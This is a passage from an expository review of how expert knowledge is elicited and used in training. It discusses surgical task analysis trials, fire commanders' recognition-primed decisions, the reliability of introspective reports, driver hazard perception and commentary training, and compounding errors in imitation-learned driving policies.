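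With *p* at 0.66, the average after prompting, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of three experts will mention the item. But a panel large enough to capture the usual steps can be far too small to capture rare dangers. If only one expert in ten would mention a particular warning sign, perhaps because few have met the danger it signals, five experts would have a 41 percent chance of producing it and 15 would have a 79 percent chance. It would take 29 experts to reach 95 percent.

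Published advice on how many experts to interview varies widely. Sullivan and colleagues cite work in other fields that puts the number at two to five, and add that nobody knew how many were needed in surgery. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a method from two societies of endoscopic surgeons, gives the typical number as more than 15. It lets analysts be guided by saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new.

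It seems to take fewer experts to list all the actions in a procedure than to list all the decisions. Riggle, Wadman and colleagues (2013), in *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, studied the insertion of a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein. They drew up a list of steps from published guides and one long interview, then surveyed other physicians who regularly perform the procedure. The 13 qualified physicians who replied added no new actions, but they supplied most of the 39 decision points on the final list. Three more experts checked the list while performing the procedure on a mannequin and made only minor changes.

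The survey's design probably exaggerates the contrast between actions and decisions. It gave physicians a finished list of actions, with blank spaces for any that were missing, and asked about each action's possible outcomes and required information. Physicians answering those questions were more likely to add decisions than actions. Even so, a team that stopped interviewing once the list of actions stopped changing would have missed most of the decisions.

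Saturation can also come early because the experts resemble one another. The four transplant surgeons gave no conflicting accounts, but they all worked at the same hospital, which Morozova and colleagues acknowledge could explain the agreement. A surgeon from another city might add a good deal even if a fifth surgeon from that hospital would add nothing.

The time these analyses take pushes teams to use few experts. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of colonoscopy took about 30 hours. The catheter team needed only four hours of scheduled time from its experts, plus the time the experts spent filling in surveys.

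### Whether the training improves learners

Campbell and colleagues tested whether the recovered knowledge helps people learn cricothyrotomy. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to two groups. The control group had a lecture, a demonstration on a model, and guided practice with feedback. The second group had the same kind of session, but with slides and a script based on the interviews and a written aid to use during practice. Surgeons who didn't know which group a learner belonged to scored everyone's performance on a model. The interview-based group averaged 17.75 points out of 19 and the control group averaged 15.14, a difference of a little over one standard deviation.

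The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the scoring checklist from the same interviews as the lesson. The control group might have learned useful things that earned no points. One of the interviewed surgeons also taught the interview-based group, while the control group's instructor had seen none of the material. The groups did not differ significantly on a separate written test of the actions and decisions involved.

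Learners also rated their own abilities. The groups differed most on recognizing when *not* to perform the procedure, where the interview-based group averaged 9.0 out of 10 and the control group 5.1. (The ratings table gives group sizes of 10 and 21, but the trial had groups of 12 and 14.) This item is the closest to a safety constraint, but it measures confidence. Without a matching gain on the written test, it is unclear whether the interview-based group would hold back when they should.

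Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants and pooled some of the randomized trials. Because the trials used different scales, the reviewers compared them by the standardized mean difference, which is essentially:

d = (mean of the trained group − mean of the control group) / standard deviation

Four trials measuring knowledge of the procedure gave a *d* of 1.36 (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 2.05). Four trials measuring technical performance gave a *d* of 2.06 (1.17 to 2.96). If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 2.06 puts the average learner in the interview-based group above about 98 percent of the control group. Zehnder and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis, not limited to surgery, that found a smaller but still large effect of 0.87.

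The surgical estimates apply mainly to trainees with some surgical background. Two trials found no difference in performance among medical students, and one of those taught cricothyrotomy. Adding that trial to the analysis lowers the effect on performance to 1.58 and widens the interval to between 0.31 and 2.85. Edwards and colleagues suggest that students need some experience before they can use expert decision points. However, the cricothyrotomy trial with students was the only one in the analysis that did not report how the researchers obtained the experts' knowledge.

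It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from what the experts said. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies did not separate the source of the content from decisions about how to teach it. In one trial in the review, the control group read a technical manual and the other group used an interactive multimedia program. Another trial gave some evidence that format matters little, since learners did equally well whether they received interview-based content in a study day or through multimedia. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare ordinary expert content with interview-based content in equally well-designed lessons.

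### From better scores to safer patients

Nearly all of these trials measured test answers or performance in simulations. Edwards and colleagues found only one study, by Velmahos and colleagues (2004), that reported outcomes directly related to patient care. Velmahos and colleagues taught trainees to insert central venous catheters and then assessed them on real patients. Patients treated by trainees who received the interview-based training had no complications, while those treated by the conventionally trained group had two. Edwards and colleagues caution that the study may have been too small to detect a difference in complications.

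The study was almost certainly too small to show whether better training reduces complications. Riggle and colleagues cite a rate of about 3.9 percent for mechanical complications, such as damage to a blood vessel or lung. If better training halved that rate, a trial would need roughly 1,200 insertions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, by the standard calculation. Infections would need a separate calculation.

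Edwards and colleagues also argue indirectly that training may prevent harm by improving performance. They cite a review in which 21 of 24 studies linked surgeons' technical performance to patient outcomes. The argument is plausible, but surgeons who perform better may also have more experience, have better judgment or work in better hospitals. A trainee who gains two points on a checklist does not necessarily gain those advantages.

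## Fire commanders and dangers they seldom meet

A neonatal nurse sees many infected babies over a career, but a fire commander may meet a particular danger once or never, and often has less than a minute to respond. *Sources of Power* (Klein, 1998) gives a well-known example.

A lieutenant led a hose crew into a one-story house to put out a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it roared back. They tried again with the same result and retreated a few steps. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong, which he credited to a sixth sense, and ordered everyone out. The floor where they had been standing then collapsed. The main fire was in a basement that the lieutenant didn't know existed.

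Under close questioning, the lieutenant recalled three cues. The water had less effect than it should have, the living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire could explain, and the house was very quiet for a fire giving off so much heat. A fire in the basement explains all three, because the crew was spraying the wrong place while heat rose through a floor that muffled the noise. But the lieutenant did not work this out at the time. He expected a kitchen fire to respond to water and a hot fire to be loud, and he ordered the crew out because he no longer understood what the fire was doing.

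### What a learner could infer from the order to leave

The only visible result of all this was the order to leave. A learner trained on a recording of the crew's movements might infer "leave if two attempts with water fail", "leave a kitchen fire after a few minutes" or "leave this house".

The first rule is unreliable. At a fire in a plastics factory, another commander watched for the white smoke that shows water is reaching a fire. After about 30 seconds without any, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside and sent firefighters to open the roof to let out heat and smoke. The water had failed in both buildings, but only the crew in the house left at once. The house differed from the factory in its combination of heat and quiet.

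Helmets fitted with a thermometer and a microphone would record the heat and the quiet as part of the state *s*. The learner would still need to know how loud a fire that hot normally is. Recordings of ordinary fires could teach this, since they would contain heat, noise and the effect of water together. But the imitation objective L does not require a policy to predict how a fire will respond, so a policy could score well without ever forming the expectation that the lieutenant's fire violated.

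### The recognition-primed decision model

The basement fire almost certainly comes from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. They identified 156 decision points, and the officers decided in under a minute at about 78 percent of them.

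At 127 of the decision points (81 percent), the commander recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. In three of these cases, the commander recalled a specific past incident. One saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Commanders consciously compared options at only 18 decision points, and had to devise a response at the other 11. This was less comparison than the researchers had expected. They had thought it radical to hypothesize that commanders under time pressure would compare just two options.

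The 81 percent figure depends on what counts as a decision point. Officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative. The more alternatives they suggested, the more decisions they would have classed as recognition. They also had no formal measure of agreement between coders. But they chose difficult incidents and asked first about deliberate comparison, which should have made comparisons easier to find. The finding that commanders seldom compared options is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

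Klein and colleagues used these accounts to build the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander takes in the cues, the likely causes and the goals, and matches the situation to a prototype, a general pattern formed from many similar incidents.
2. The prototype brings with it expectations about what will happen next, and a queue of usual responses with the most typical first.
3. If the match is good, the commander carries out the first response. If something is unusual, the commander imagines carrying it out and looks for what could go wrong.
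4. The commander then goes ahead with the response, modifies it, or rejects it and considers the next one.
5. If events break the expectations, the commander reassesses the situation, as the lieutenant did.

A rescue from a highway overpass shows how a commander can reject an action without anyone seeing it. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down over the supports of a road sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The standard rescue harness fastens from the front. The commander imagined moving her into position and realized that this would endanger her and the crew. He then imagined fastening the harness from behind and realized that this would severely strain her back. He rejected a second device, a strap, for the same reasons, and could not think of another way to use it simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he thought of the ladder belt, which firefighters use to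 clip themselves to a ladder. All this took less than a minute, and a recording would contain only the order to fetch the belt.

The belt was a poor choice. Ladder belts fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slipped through hers and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists. A policy that imitated the rescue would learn to use the belt. In the interview, the commander gave his reasons against the harness, one of which tests had confirmed the day after the rescue, and said that a rope would have been better.

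Commanders could seldom describe a rejected option like the harness, because more than one option came up at only 28 of the 156 decision points. At the others, the commander had usually acted without thinking of the dangerous alternative. The interviewers asked what a novice might have done in those cases. In one house fire, a commander had sent a crew inside with a hose and had never considered attacking through the back windows. When asked, he explained that water from the back would drive the fire further into the house. He said attacking from there might still be right if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if neighboring buildings were at risk. His answer contains a safety rule and its exceptions, but he worked it out in the interview rather than remembering it from the fire.

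### The case against experts' reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that when people explain their own behavior after the event, they often judge what would plausibly have caused such behavior rather than consult a memory of what went on in their minds. The explanation will be correct if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers influenced people's behavior without the people being able to report it. In one, volunteers received electric shocks during a learning task. The experimenter then asked them to repeat it, giving some a good reason and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned better the second time and reacted less physically to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks were mild. Yet they did not rate the shocks as significantly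 less painful than the other group did.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of hindsight, volunteers wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen freely to write them moved toward the view they had argued. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A control group remembered correctly. Similarly, an officer who learns that a basement was burning beneath him might remember more heat and silence than he noticed at the time.

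The published accounts of the basement fire vary. In the fullest one, from the 1988 study, the officer is a captain, the house has two and a half stories, and the fire took place ten years before the interview. His men believed a colleague was missing, so he was still inside when the floor of the next room collapsed, and he escaped through a window. A shorter version in the same study has the crew leaving within a minute of the collapse and doesn't mention his escape. The researchers may have introduced some of these differences. All the versions agree about the heat, the quiet and the ineffective water, but they probably all rest on one interview.

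### A correct judgment with a mistaken reason

Klein also describes a case in which investigators could check an expert's reason against a recording. Near the end of the Persian Gulf War, Michael Riley was in charge of air defense on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester when a radar contact appeared off the coast of Kuwait. Within seconds he believed it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile, but American A-6 aircraft were returning over the same area at the same speed and looked the same on radar. Altitude was the only dependable difference, so Riley waited about 44 seconds for a reading before he fired at the contact, which turned out to be a missile.

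Riley, who had come to think he had ESP, told interviewers that the contact had seemed to accelerate as it left the coast. But the tape showed a constant speed, and he had made up his mind before the radar had swept often enough to reveal any acceleration. Rob Ellis, a defense researcher, suggested that the missile's altitude explained the impression. The missile was flying at about 1,000 feet and the aircraft usually flew at 2,000 to 3,000, so radar clutter from the land would have hidden the missile for longer. It would have first appeared farther out to sea than an aircraft, and so would have seemed to cover the distance unusually fast.

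If Ellis is right, the cue was on the tape, but experts who studied the tape without Riley's account found no way to tell the missile from an aircraft. His account was wrong about the acceleration, but the investigators learned from it where to look. Even so, one correct call is weak evidence of skill. Riley had warned his crew that an attack was likely, so he may have been readier than usual to see a missile. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

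### Which reports can be trusted

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that people can report what they were paying attention to at the time. They attribute the errors to questions about things that people never attended to and so have to infer. They also give more weight to specific answers. Someone who says they solved a problem by breaking it into parts may only be guessing at their method. But if they immediately name the parts, and these fit other evidence about how they reached the solution, the answer is harder to explain unless they remember it.

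By this standard, we learn almost nothing from "a sixth sense," but "it was too quiet" is useful because it is specific and matches what firefighters later found. The match would be more convincing if the officer had mentioned the quiet before he learned about the basement. Riley's report of acceleration was just as specific, but it didn't match the tape.

Klein and colleagues cite this reply in defense of their interviews. They say they never simply asked officers why they had acted, but asked them to recreate what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at a given moment. However, their interview guide includes a question about how the officer selected an option and what rule he was following, which comes close to asking why. Their better defense is that they treat the accounts as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model.

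Some interview researchers no longer try to recover past thoughts. Van Braak, de Groot and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting tacit knowledge*, discuss interviews in which professionals watch videos of their own work. They argue that recall may be inaccurate even with a video, because people may censor themselves or unintentionally produce a convincing story. They recommend asking professionals to interpret their behavior as they watch it, and treating the answers as their current understanding.

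The remark about the back windows is an answer of this kind. Fire researchers could test whether water from the back drives a fire into a house, even if the commander had never thought about it. That may be enough for safety training, as long as nobody assumes the commander's own decisions follow the rule he stated.

Two kinds of report are therefore still fairly trustworthy despite the objection. One is a description of what the expert saw, heard or expected at a particular moment, especially if the expert gives it soon afterwards and a recording supports it. The other is a claim about the danger itself that someone can test separately. An expert's account of what caused their decision deserves less trust, however confident they are.

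The dispute continues in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025). The paper re-examines Nisbett and Wilson's well-known experiment with shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings, and argues that sceptics are wrong about what we should expect introspection to reveal.

Even a true report can be hard for a learner to use. The commander at the plastics factory ordered his men off the roof because it felt spongy. Klein and colleagues say this feeling can't be described, and that all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced firefighters. A learner needs to walk on both sound and weakened roofs as well as know the rule, just as a learner needs examples of the nurses' "sick eyes".

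### When intuition deserves trust

An expert may report a cue accurately and still be wrong about what it means. Klein, who spent much of his career studying successful intuitions, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who spent much of his documenting faulty ones. They agree on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

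Kahneman and Klein consider firefighting a fairly regular environment, since a building probably gives some sign before it collapses. They therefore trust an experienced commander's feeling about a building more than a trader's feeling about a stock. Confidence alone doesn't justify trusting an intuition, because a skilled intuition and a mistaken one can feel the same. Feedback can also be misleading. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to confirm his hunches about who would develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted.

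Experts don't meet the condition about practice for dangers they have never faced. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding of the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. Firefighters have had no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves.

The officer in the basement fire had not expected a fire below him either, but he had long experience of ordinary house fires and could tell that this one was different. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice such anomalies as a mark of real expertise. Knowing common situations well can therefore give an expert some protection from a rare danger. In the 1988 study, however, an anomaly of this kind prompted the decision at only three of the 156 decision points.

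This protection works only if the danger changes something familiar early enough for the commander to act. If weakened supports gave way in a fire that otherwise looked and sounded normal, the commander would have no warning. The commander also needs a safe action that doesn't require understanding what is happening, just as the officer in the house could leave.

In another incident from the 1988 study, firefighters faced a fire at an oil and gas pumping station. They had never seen anything like it, and the town was built over pipes running from the station. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third planning. "Our heads were like stone", the commander said. They contained the fire in a week, largely because they eventually called in consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see at once what was needed. People who collect safety knowledge could likewise interview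 the few specialists who often face a danger that is rare for everyone else.

Feedback about precautions is also one-sided. The officer learned that he had been right to order his crew out because the floor collapsed. If it had held, he might never have known whether they needed to leave. The story would also have been less memorable, so interviews about memorable incidents are likely to include more justified alarms than false ones. Staying too long gives equally poor feedback, because the crew usually comes to no harm. Klein and colleagues saw that commanders tended to fight fires for too long. When one commander gave up a burning high-rise to save the rest of a downtown block, a subordinate strongly disagreed and wanted to keep fighting the original fire.

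Simulations can supply some of the missing practice. Klein recommends giving trainees many common cases, so that they learn what is typical, and a variety of rare ones. A trainee who withdraws from a simulated building can also find out what would have happened to anyone who stayed.

### Asking experts before they know the outcome

Researchers have continued to collect firefighters' accounts. For example, *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* analyzes expert reports to sort the cues that firefighters use at a fire. Reports given after a fire are always affected by hindsight, and careful sorting does not remove it.

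One alternative is to stop a video before the outcome and ask the viewer what will happen next. McGuigan, Andersson and colleagues (2026) built such a test for Swedish police in *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts*. Four expert police teachers helped draw up ten scenarios, and nine rated them for realism and for how well they might separate skilled from less skilled officers. The team filmed six from an officer's point of view and kept four after pilot testing. They suggest the method could work for firefighting, where it would show whether an expert can recognize a danger before learning how the incident ended.

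They have not yet tested whether experts do better than novices. All ten scenarios end in violence, so someone who predicted an attack every time would always be right. The test would also need encounters that end peacefully, and a version for firefighters would need hot, quiet houses where the floor holds.

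## Experienced drivers and hazards that never materialize

A fire commander may meet a particular danger once in a career, but every day drivers pass places where someone could step into the road, though almost always nobody does. Psychologists call the skill of anticipating such dangers hazard perception. Lehtonen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2017), in *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists*, define it as the ability to perceive and anticipate traffic situations that have a high probability of leading to a crash.

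A hazard is overt if it is fully visible, like a pedestrian walking toward a crossing, and covert if it is hidden, like a child behind a parked van. Either kind is acute if the driver must react at once to avoid a collision, and latent if there are so far only cues that it may develop. A driver who slows beside a van is responding to a covert, latent hazard, which never becomes acute if no child appears.

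### How researchers measure hazard perception

In the usual test, people watch video filmed from the driver's seat and press a button as soon as they notice a hazard. *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* (Gharib, Zare-Sadeghi and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of 15 novice and 16 experienced drivers, all men, who watched 35 clips of about eight seconds each in a brain scanner. The novices took 3.58 seconds on average to respond and missed about 40 percent of the hazards, while the experienced drivers took 1.32 seconds and missed about 11 percent. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 30 meters in the extra 2.26 seconds. The experienced drivers' scans showed more activity in several regions involved in vision and attention, but scans can't show what a driver expected to happen.

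Age may explain some of the gap, since the novices averaged 22 years old and the experienced drivers 41. The researchers also told everyone to expect a hazard in each clip, so a person who pressed the button readily would score well without noticing more than the others. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* (Sun and Hua, 2019) cites a study in which untrained novices responded late because they were less willing to call a situation hazardous.

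Tests that include safe places can separate this willingness from skill. Lehtonen's team did so in a game for 36 children and 22 adults, who watched video filmed from a bicycle. The game stopped each clip, covered the picture and asked the player which of two or three places held a potential hazard. The researchers measured the ability to tell dangerous places from safe ones as:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

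The hit rate is the share of dangerous places that the player marks, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe places they mark. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A player who marks 80 percent of the dangerous places and 20 percent of the safe ones has a d′ of 1.68. Another who marks 95 percent and 50 percent has a d′ of 1.64. The two are about equally skilled, but the second is more cautious.

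The game counted a bus stop or the corner of a building as a hazard if someone could have emerged from behind it, whether or not anyone did. Button tests usually require a hazard to appear. In Sun and Hua's test, for example, three expert drivers marked a "hazard window" for each clip, from when the hazard first became detectable until it was too late to avoid a collision. Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017), in *Commentary driver training*, had to move the start of some windows earlier because viewers in a previous experiment had correctly identified the hazard before the window opened. Without such a correction, a driver who reacts to the van before the child appears may get no credit.

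### Seeing a hazard and judging it

Experienced drivers usually respond sooner in these tests, although *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* (2021) notes some exceptions. A faster response could mean that they look at the hazard sooner or that they take less time to decide it is dangerous. Eye tracking lets researchers split the response time in two:

response time = time until the first look at the hazard + time from that look to the response

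*The development of hazard perception* (Huestegge, Skottke and colleagues, 2009) compared 20 inexperienced drivers, who had been driving for nine months on average, with 20 who had been driving for an average of five years. Each person saw 90 photographs of traffic for two seconds each and pressed a key if the scene called for slowing down. The experienced drivers responded faster overall, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how soon they first looked at the hazard, so the experienced drivers gained their advantage after that look. Both groups pressed the key for about the same share of scenes, so the experienced drivers do not seem to have been more cautious.

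Malone and Brünken got nearly the opposite result with animated scenes in *Detection or Appraisal*. Their 22 experienced drivers looked at more of the hazards than the 15 learners did, and sooner. After looking, they responded more reliably than the learners but no faster. The groups did about equally well on seven scenes without a hazard, which again suggests that the experienced drivers weren't simply readier to press the key.

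Malone and Brünken suggest that the difference arises because a photograph shows the hazard from the start, so knowing where one is likely to appear helps little. That is plausible, but neither team showed the same scenes both as stills and in motion. Sun and Hua also cite video studies in which novices saw hazards as soon as experienced drivers did, so movement can't be the whole explanation.

The type of hazard may matter more. In *Some hazards are more attractive than others*, Crundall, Chapman and colleagues tested learners, moderately experienced drivers and driving instructors in a simulator. Learners were slower to look at hazards and especially likely to miss hidden ones, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked truck. The moderately experienced drivers looked at hazards as early as the instructors, but only the instructors' early detection led to a difference in speed,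 and only for some types of hazard.

Novice and experienced drivers differ little in their general habits of looking. Robbins and Chapman (2019), in *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience?*, reviewed 18 eye-tracking studies and pooled the results of 13. Novices searched a narrower area from side to side, but there was no overall difference in how long drivers looked at each point, how many points they looked at or how widely they searched up and down.

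These studies support a difference in how drivers judge hazards more consistently than a difference in when they first see them. Huestegge and colleagues found that experienced drivers judged hazards faster, Malone and Brünken found that they judged them more reliably, and it was the instructors who changed speed after looking early. A difference in judgment is harder to record in demonstrations, because two drivers can look at the same van at the same moment and only one of them may consider that a child could be behind it.

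### What each sensor records

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior*, recorded the steering, braking and speed of 35 drivers in a simulator. Most drivers hardly steered or changed lane position when they met a hazard, so the researchers had to rely mainly on speed and braking.

Braking was also hard to interpret. When a car signaled and moved into the driver's lane, only 46 percent of the drivers braked. Those who didn't brake were traveling at about 46 kilometers an hour when the event began, and those who did were traveling at about 59 when they braked. The comparison is rough because the speeds come from different moments, but some of the drivers who didn't brake may have been going slowly enough that they didn't need to. A log that shows no reaction can therefore come from a driver who noticed nothing or from one who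 had prepared early.

An eye tracker also records where the driver looked. Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003) took gaze in a simulator as the sign that a driver had recognized a risk, and found that young novices did worst. This measure works even if the hazard never appears, since a look at the front edge of a parked truck counts whether or not anyone steps out. But gaze only partly records what the driver knows, because people can watch something from the corner of an eye, or look straight at it while thinking about something else. *Effects of Cognitive, Simulator, and Real-World Training on Novice Driver Gaze Behaviour* (2026) therefore distinguishes gaze, which researchers can observe, from attention.

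Experienced drivers' gaze also reflects their mistakes. *Self-explaining roads* (Theeuwes, 2021) describes a field study in Finland, Sweden and Denmark in which cameras recorded drivers' head movements as they approached roundabouts. The drivers looked mainly to the left, where traffic usually came from, even when none was coming. When a stunt cyclist approached from the right, many didn't turn their heads to look, and those drivers typically failed to give way. Theeuwes attributes this to expectations that people learn largely without realizing it. A system trained on these drivers' gaze would also learn to neglect the right, and asking the drivers might not have revealed the problem.

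Asking drivers is still the most direct way to learn what they expected. After the button test, Sun and Hua asked 40 novices and 35 experienced drivers to rate the danger in each clip. Drivers had responded more slowly to hidden hazards than to visible ones but rated the hidden ones as riskier, so the slower responses didn't mean that they thought those hazards less serious. However, they gave these ratings during a replay, when they already knew that the hazard would emerge. The ratings were also only weakly related to behavior. Higher ratings went with shorter response times for hidden hazards (a correlation of −0.31), but the relationship was not significant for visible ones.

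For a driver passing the parked van, the three sources would hold roughly the following:

| What happens | Log of steering and braking | Eye tracker | Question to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car slows from 30 to 20 | Yes | No | Usually |
| The driver looks at the gap under the van | No | Yes | Only if the driver remembers |
| The driver thinks a child could step out | No | A hint at most | Yes, if the driver was aware of it |
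| The driver rejects swinging wide | No | Perhaps a glance at the oncoming lane | Yes, if the option came to mind |

### Slowing down when nothing happens

If a child stepped out from behind one parked van in 10,000 (an invented figure), a log of 10,000 careful passes would contain about 9,999 in which the driver slowed down and no child appeared. For each of those passes, the log would show a delay of a second or two and no benefit from slowing down.

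Slowing down has a large benefit on the one pass when a child steps out. Assume that the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared. If the child steps out 15 meters ahead, a car traveling at 20 miles an hour stops just in time, in just under 15 meters. At 30 miles an hour, the car needs about 26 meters to stop. It covers more than 13 of them before the driver touches the brake, and it hits the child at about 28 miles an hour.

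More recordings would help somewhat. If drivers slow beside vans more often than on open stretches of the same street, and the log includes the vans, the slowing no longer looks random. But a parked van also narrows the road, and drivers may slow to avoid scraping it. A policy that learned to slow only where the road narrows would not slow for a hedge set back from the road, which can also hide a child. Eye tracking could help separate the two reasons, because a driver worried about scraping the van would probably look at its side, and one worried about a child would probably look at the gap underneath or the front edge.

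The slowing may also be rarer in ordinary recordings than this example implies. In the simulator study of learners and instructors, drivers with moderate experience looked at hazards early but did not adjust their speed as the instructors did. Developers who train self-driving systems on human driving would therefore need to know whose driving they have recorded as well as how much.

### Commentary driving

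Police forces and advanced driving schools have long used commentary driving, in which drivers say aloud what they can see, what might happen and what they intend to do about it. A driver approaching the van might say that they are slowing down because a child could be behind it. Unlike the log, the commentary records the hazard even if nobody appears.

Learners seem to benefit from commentary training. Crundall, Andrews and colleagues (2010), in *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator*, assessed learners on a simulated route with nine hazards and then trained one group in commentary. In later simulated driving, the trained group crashed less often than the untrained drivers, who behaved as though the hazards had surprised them. The trained group also slowed down and braked sooner as they approached hazards.

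In *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers*, Isler, Starkey and Williamson tested 24 drivers aged 18 or 19 and eight experienced ones. Participants had to identify hazards on video while using a mouse to keep a moving dot inside a square, which stood in for steering. Eight of the young drivers and all the experienced ones then practiced giving a commentary on 12 clips. Afterwards, the trained young drivers found 77.2 percent of the hazards in a new set of clips, compared with 62.5 percent for the 16 untrained young drivers and 75.0 percent for the experienced drivers.

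The trained group had scored 73.1 percent before training, so its score rose only slightly. The new clips were probably harder, since the experienced drivers had found 87.5 percent of the hazards in the first set. The comparison with the untrained young drivers is more informative because the researchers assigned the young drivers to groups at random, but eight people is a very small group.

These trainees made up their own commentaries without ever hearing an expert's, and they mentioned about as many hazards as the experienced drivers (115 on average, against 111). The training therefore can't have worked by passing on an expert's knowledge. More likely, the young drivers could already recognize many of the hazards but weren't giving them priority. Isler and colleagues point out that the steering task beeped at every error, while a missed hazard brought no feedback. Real driving is similar,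 since drivers find out immediately when they drift out of the lane but almost never find out that they ignored a hazard such as a parked van.

Young's team found that hearing an expert's commentary helped drivers only briefly. They randomly assigned 48 drivers to four groups and showed everyone the same 30-minute video, with the commentary for half of them and no sound for the rest. Everyone had to press a key at each hazard, which kept the comparison groups alert. In several earlier studies those groups had only watched, which may have exaggerated the benefit of training. Among drivers who stayed silent in the later tests, those who had heard the expert identified more hazards in the first block of clips, but not in the second or third, and they were no faster in any block. With about a dozen people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a modest lasting benefit.

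Giving a commentary can also slow the speaker's responses. *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses* (Young, Chapman and Crundall, 2014) found that people who gave a commentary during a hazard test responded later than people who stayed silent. A shorter, clipped style of commentary didn't help. The speakers first looked at the hazards as early as the silent group did, so the delay came after they had looked.

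The 2017 experiment narrowed down the cause. Drivers who had heard the expert and then gave their own commentary found fewer hazards and responded more slowly than speakers who had not heard the expert. A block of practice didn't remove the difference. Speakers who had received only brief instructions showed neither problem. Young and colleagues had expected an untrained commentary to take less effort, because it follows fewer rules about what to say. They also cite earlier work in which people who just described what they were looking at did not respond more slowly.

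Hazard training in general has a sizeable effect on test scores. In *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education*, Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues (2024) reviewed 57 papers covering many methods and found an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations for drivers. With an effect of that size, the average trained driver would score higher than about 78 percent of untrained drivers. They say researchers still need to find out whether gains in the early stages of the skill carry over to responses on the road, and how long those gains last.

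Drivers may react more slowly than usual while giving a full commentary at the wheel, so recording one for training data could produce a worse demonstration. Asking drivers to comment on a video of the trip afterwards avoids this, but by then they know that nothing came of the van and may not think it worth mentioning. A second experienced driver could instead comment on a video that stops at the van, as in the test for Swedish police.

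## Driving systems trained on recorded human driving

Engineers usually train self-driving systems on driving logs that contain no commentary. The earliest such systems already showed what recordings of careful drivers leave out. In the late 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The 1989 version learned from computer-drawn road scenes and drove 400 meters through a wooded area at up to 3.5 miles an hour. Later versions learned by watching a person drive and reached 20 miles an hour.

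Because the person drove well, the van stayed near the middle of the road, and the training data had no images from a van drifting toward the edge and no examples of how to steer back. Swerving on purpose would have added the swerves to the data along with the recoveries. Instead, the researchers used software to shift each camera image sideways, showing the road as it would look from an off-center van, and paired the shifted image with the steering that would bring the van back.

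Any competent driver can steer back from the edge of the road and explain how. The data lacked this skill only because the recorded driver never needed to use it.

### How small errors accumulate

The imitation objective L averages over the states the expert visited. Once the policy is driving, its own actions determine which states come next. If it steers slightly late, the car ends up a little to the right of where the expert would have been. The policy has seen fewer examples from that position, so its next error is likely to be larger.

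Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert would visit, and let T be the number of steps in the task. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the total expected cost. Then, for a policy π and an expert π*:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The square arises because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake and may then keep making mistakes for up to T more steps.

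Suppose a policy steers five times a second and makes one mistake per 1,000 steps in familiar states. The table gives the expected number of mistakes if the policy recovers at once from each one, and if it never recovers from the first:

| Length of drive | Recovers at once | Never recovers | Limit set by T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (100 steps) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 40 seconds (200 steps) | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

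When the drive is twice as long, the policy that recovers makes twice as many mistakes, while the policy that doesn't recover makes nearly four times as many.

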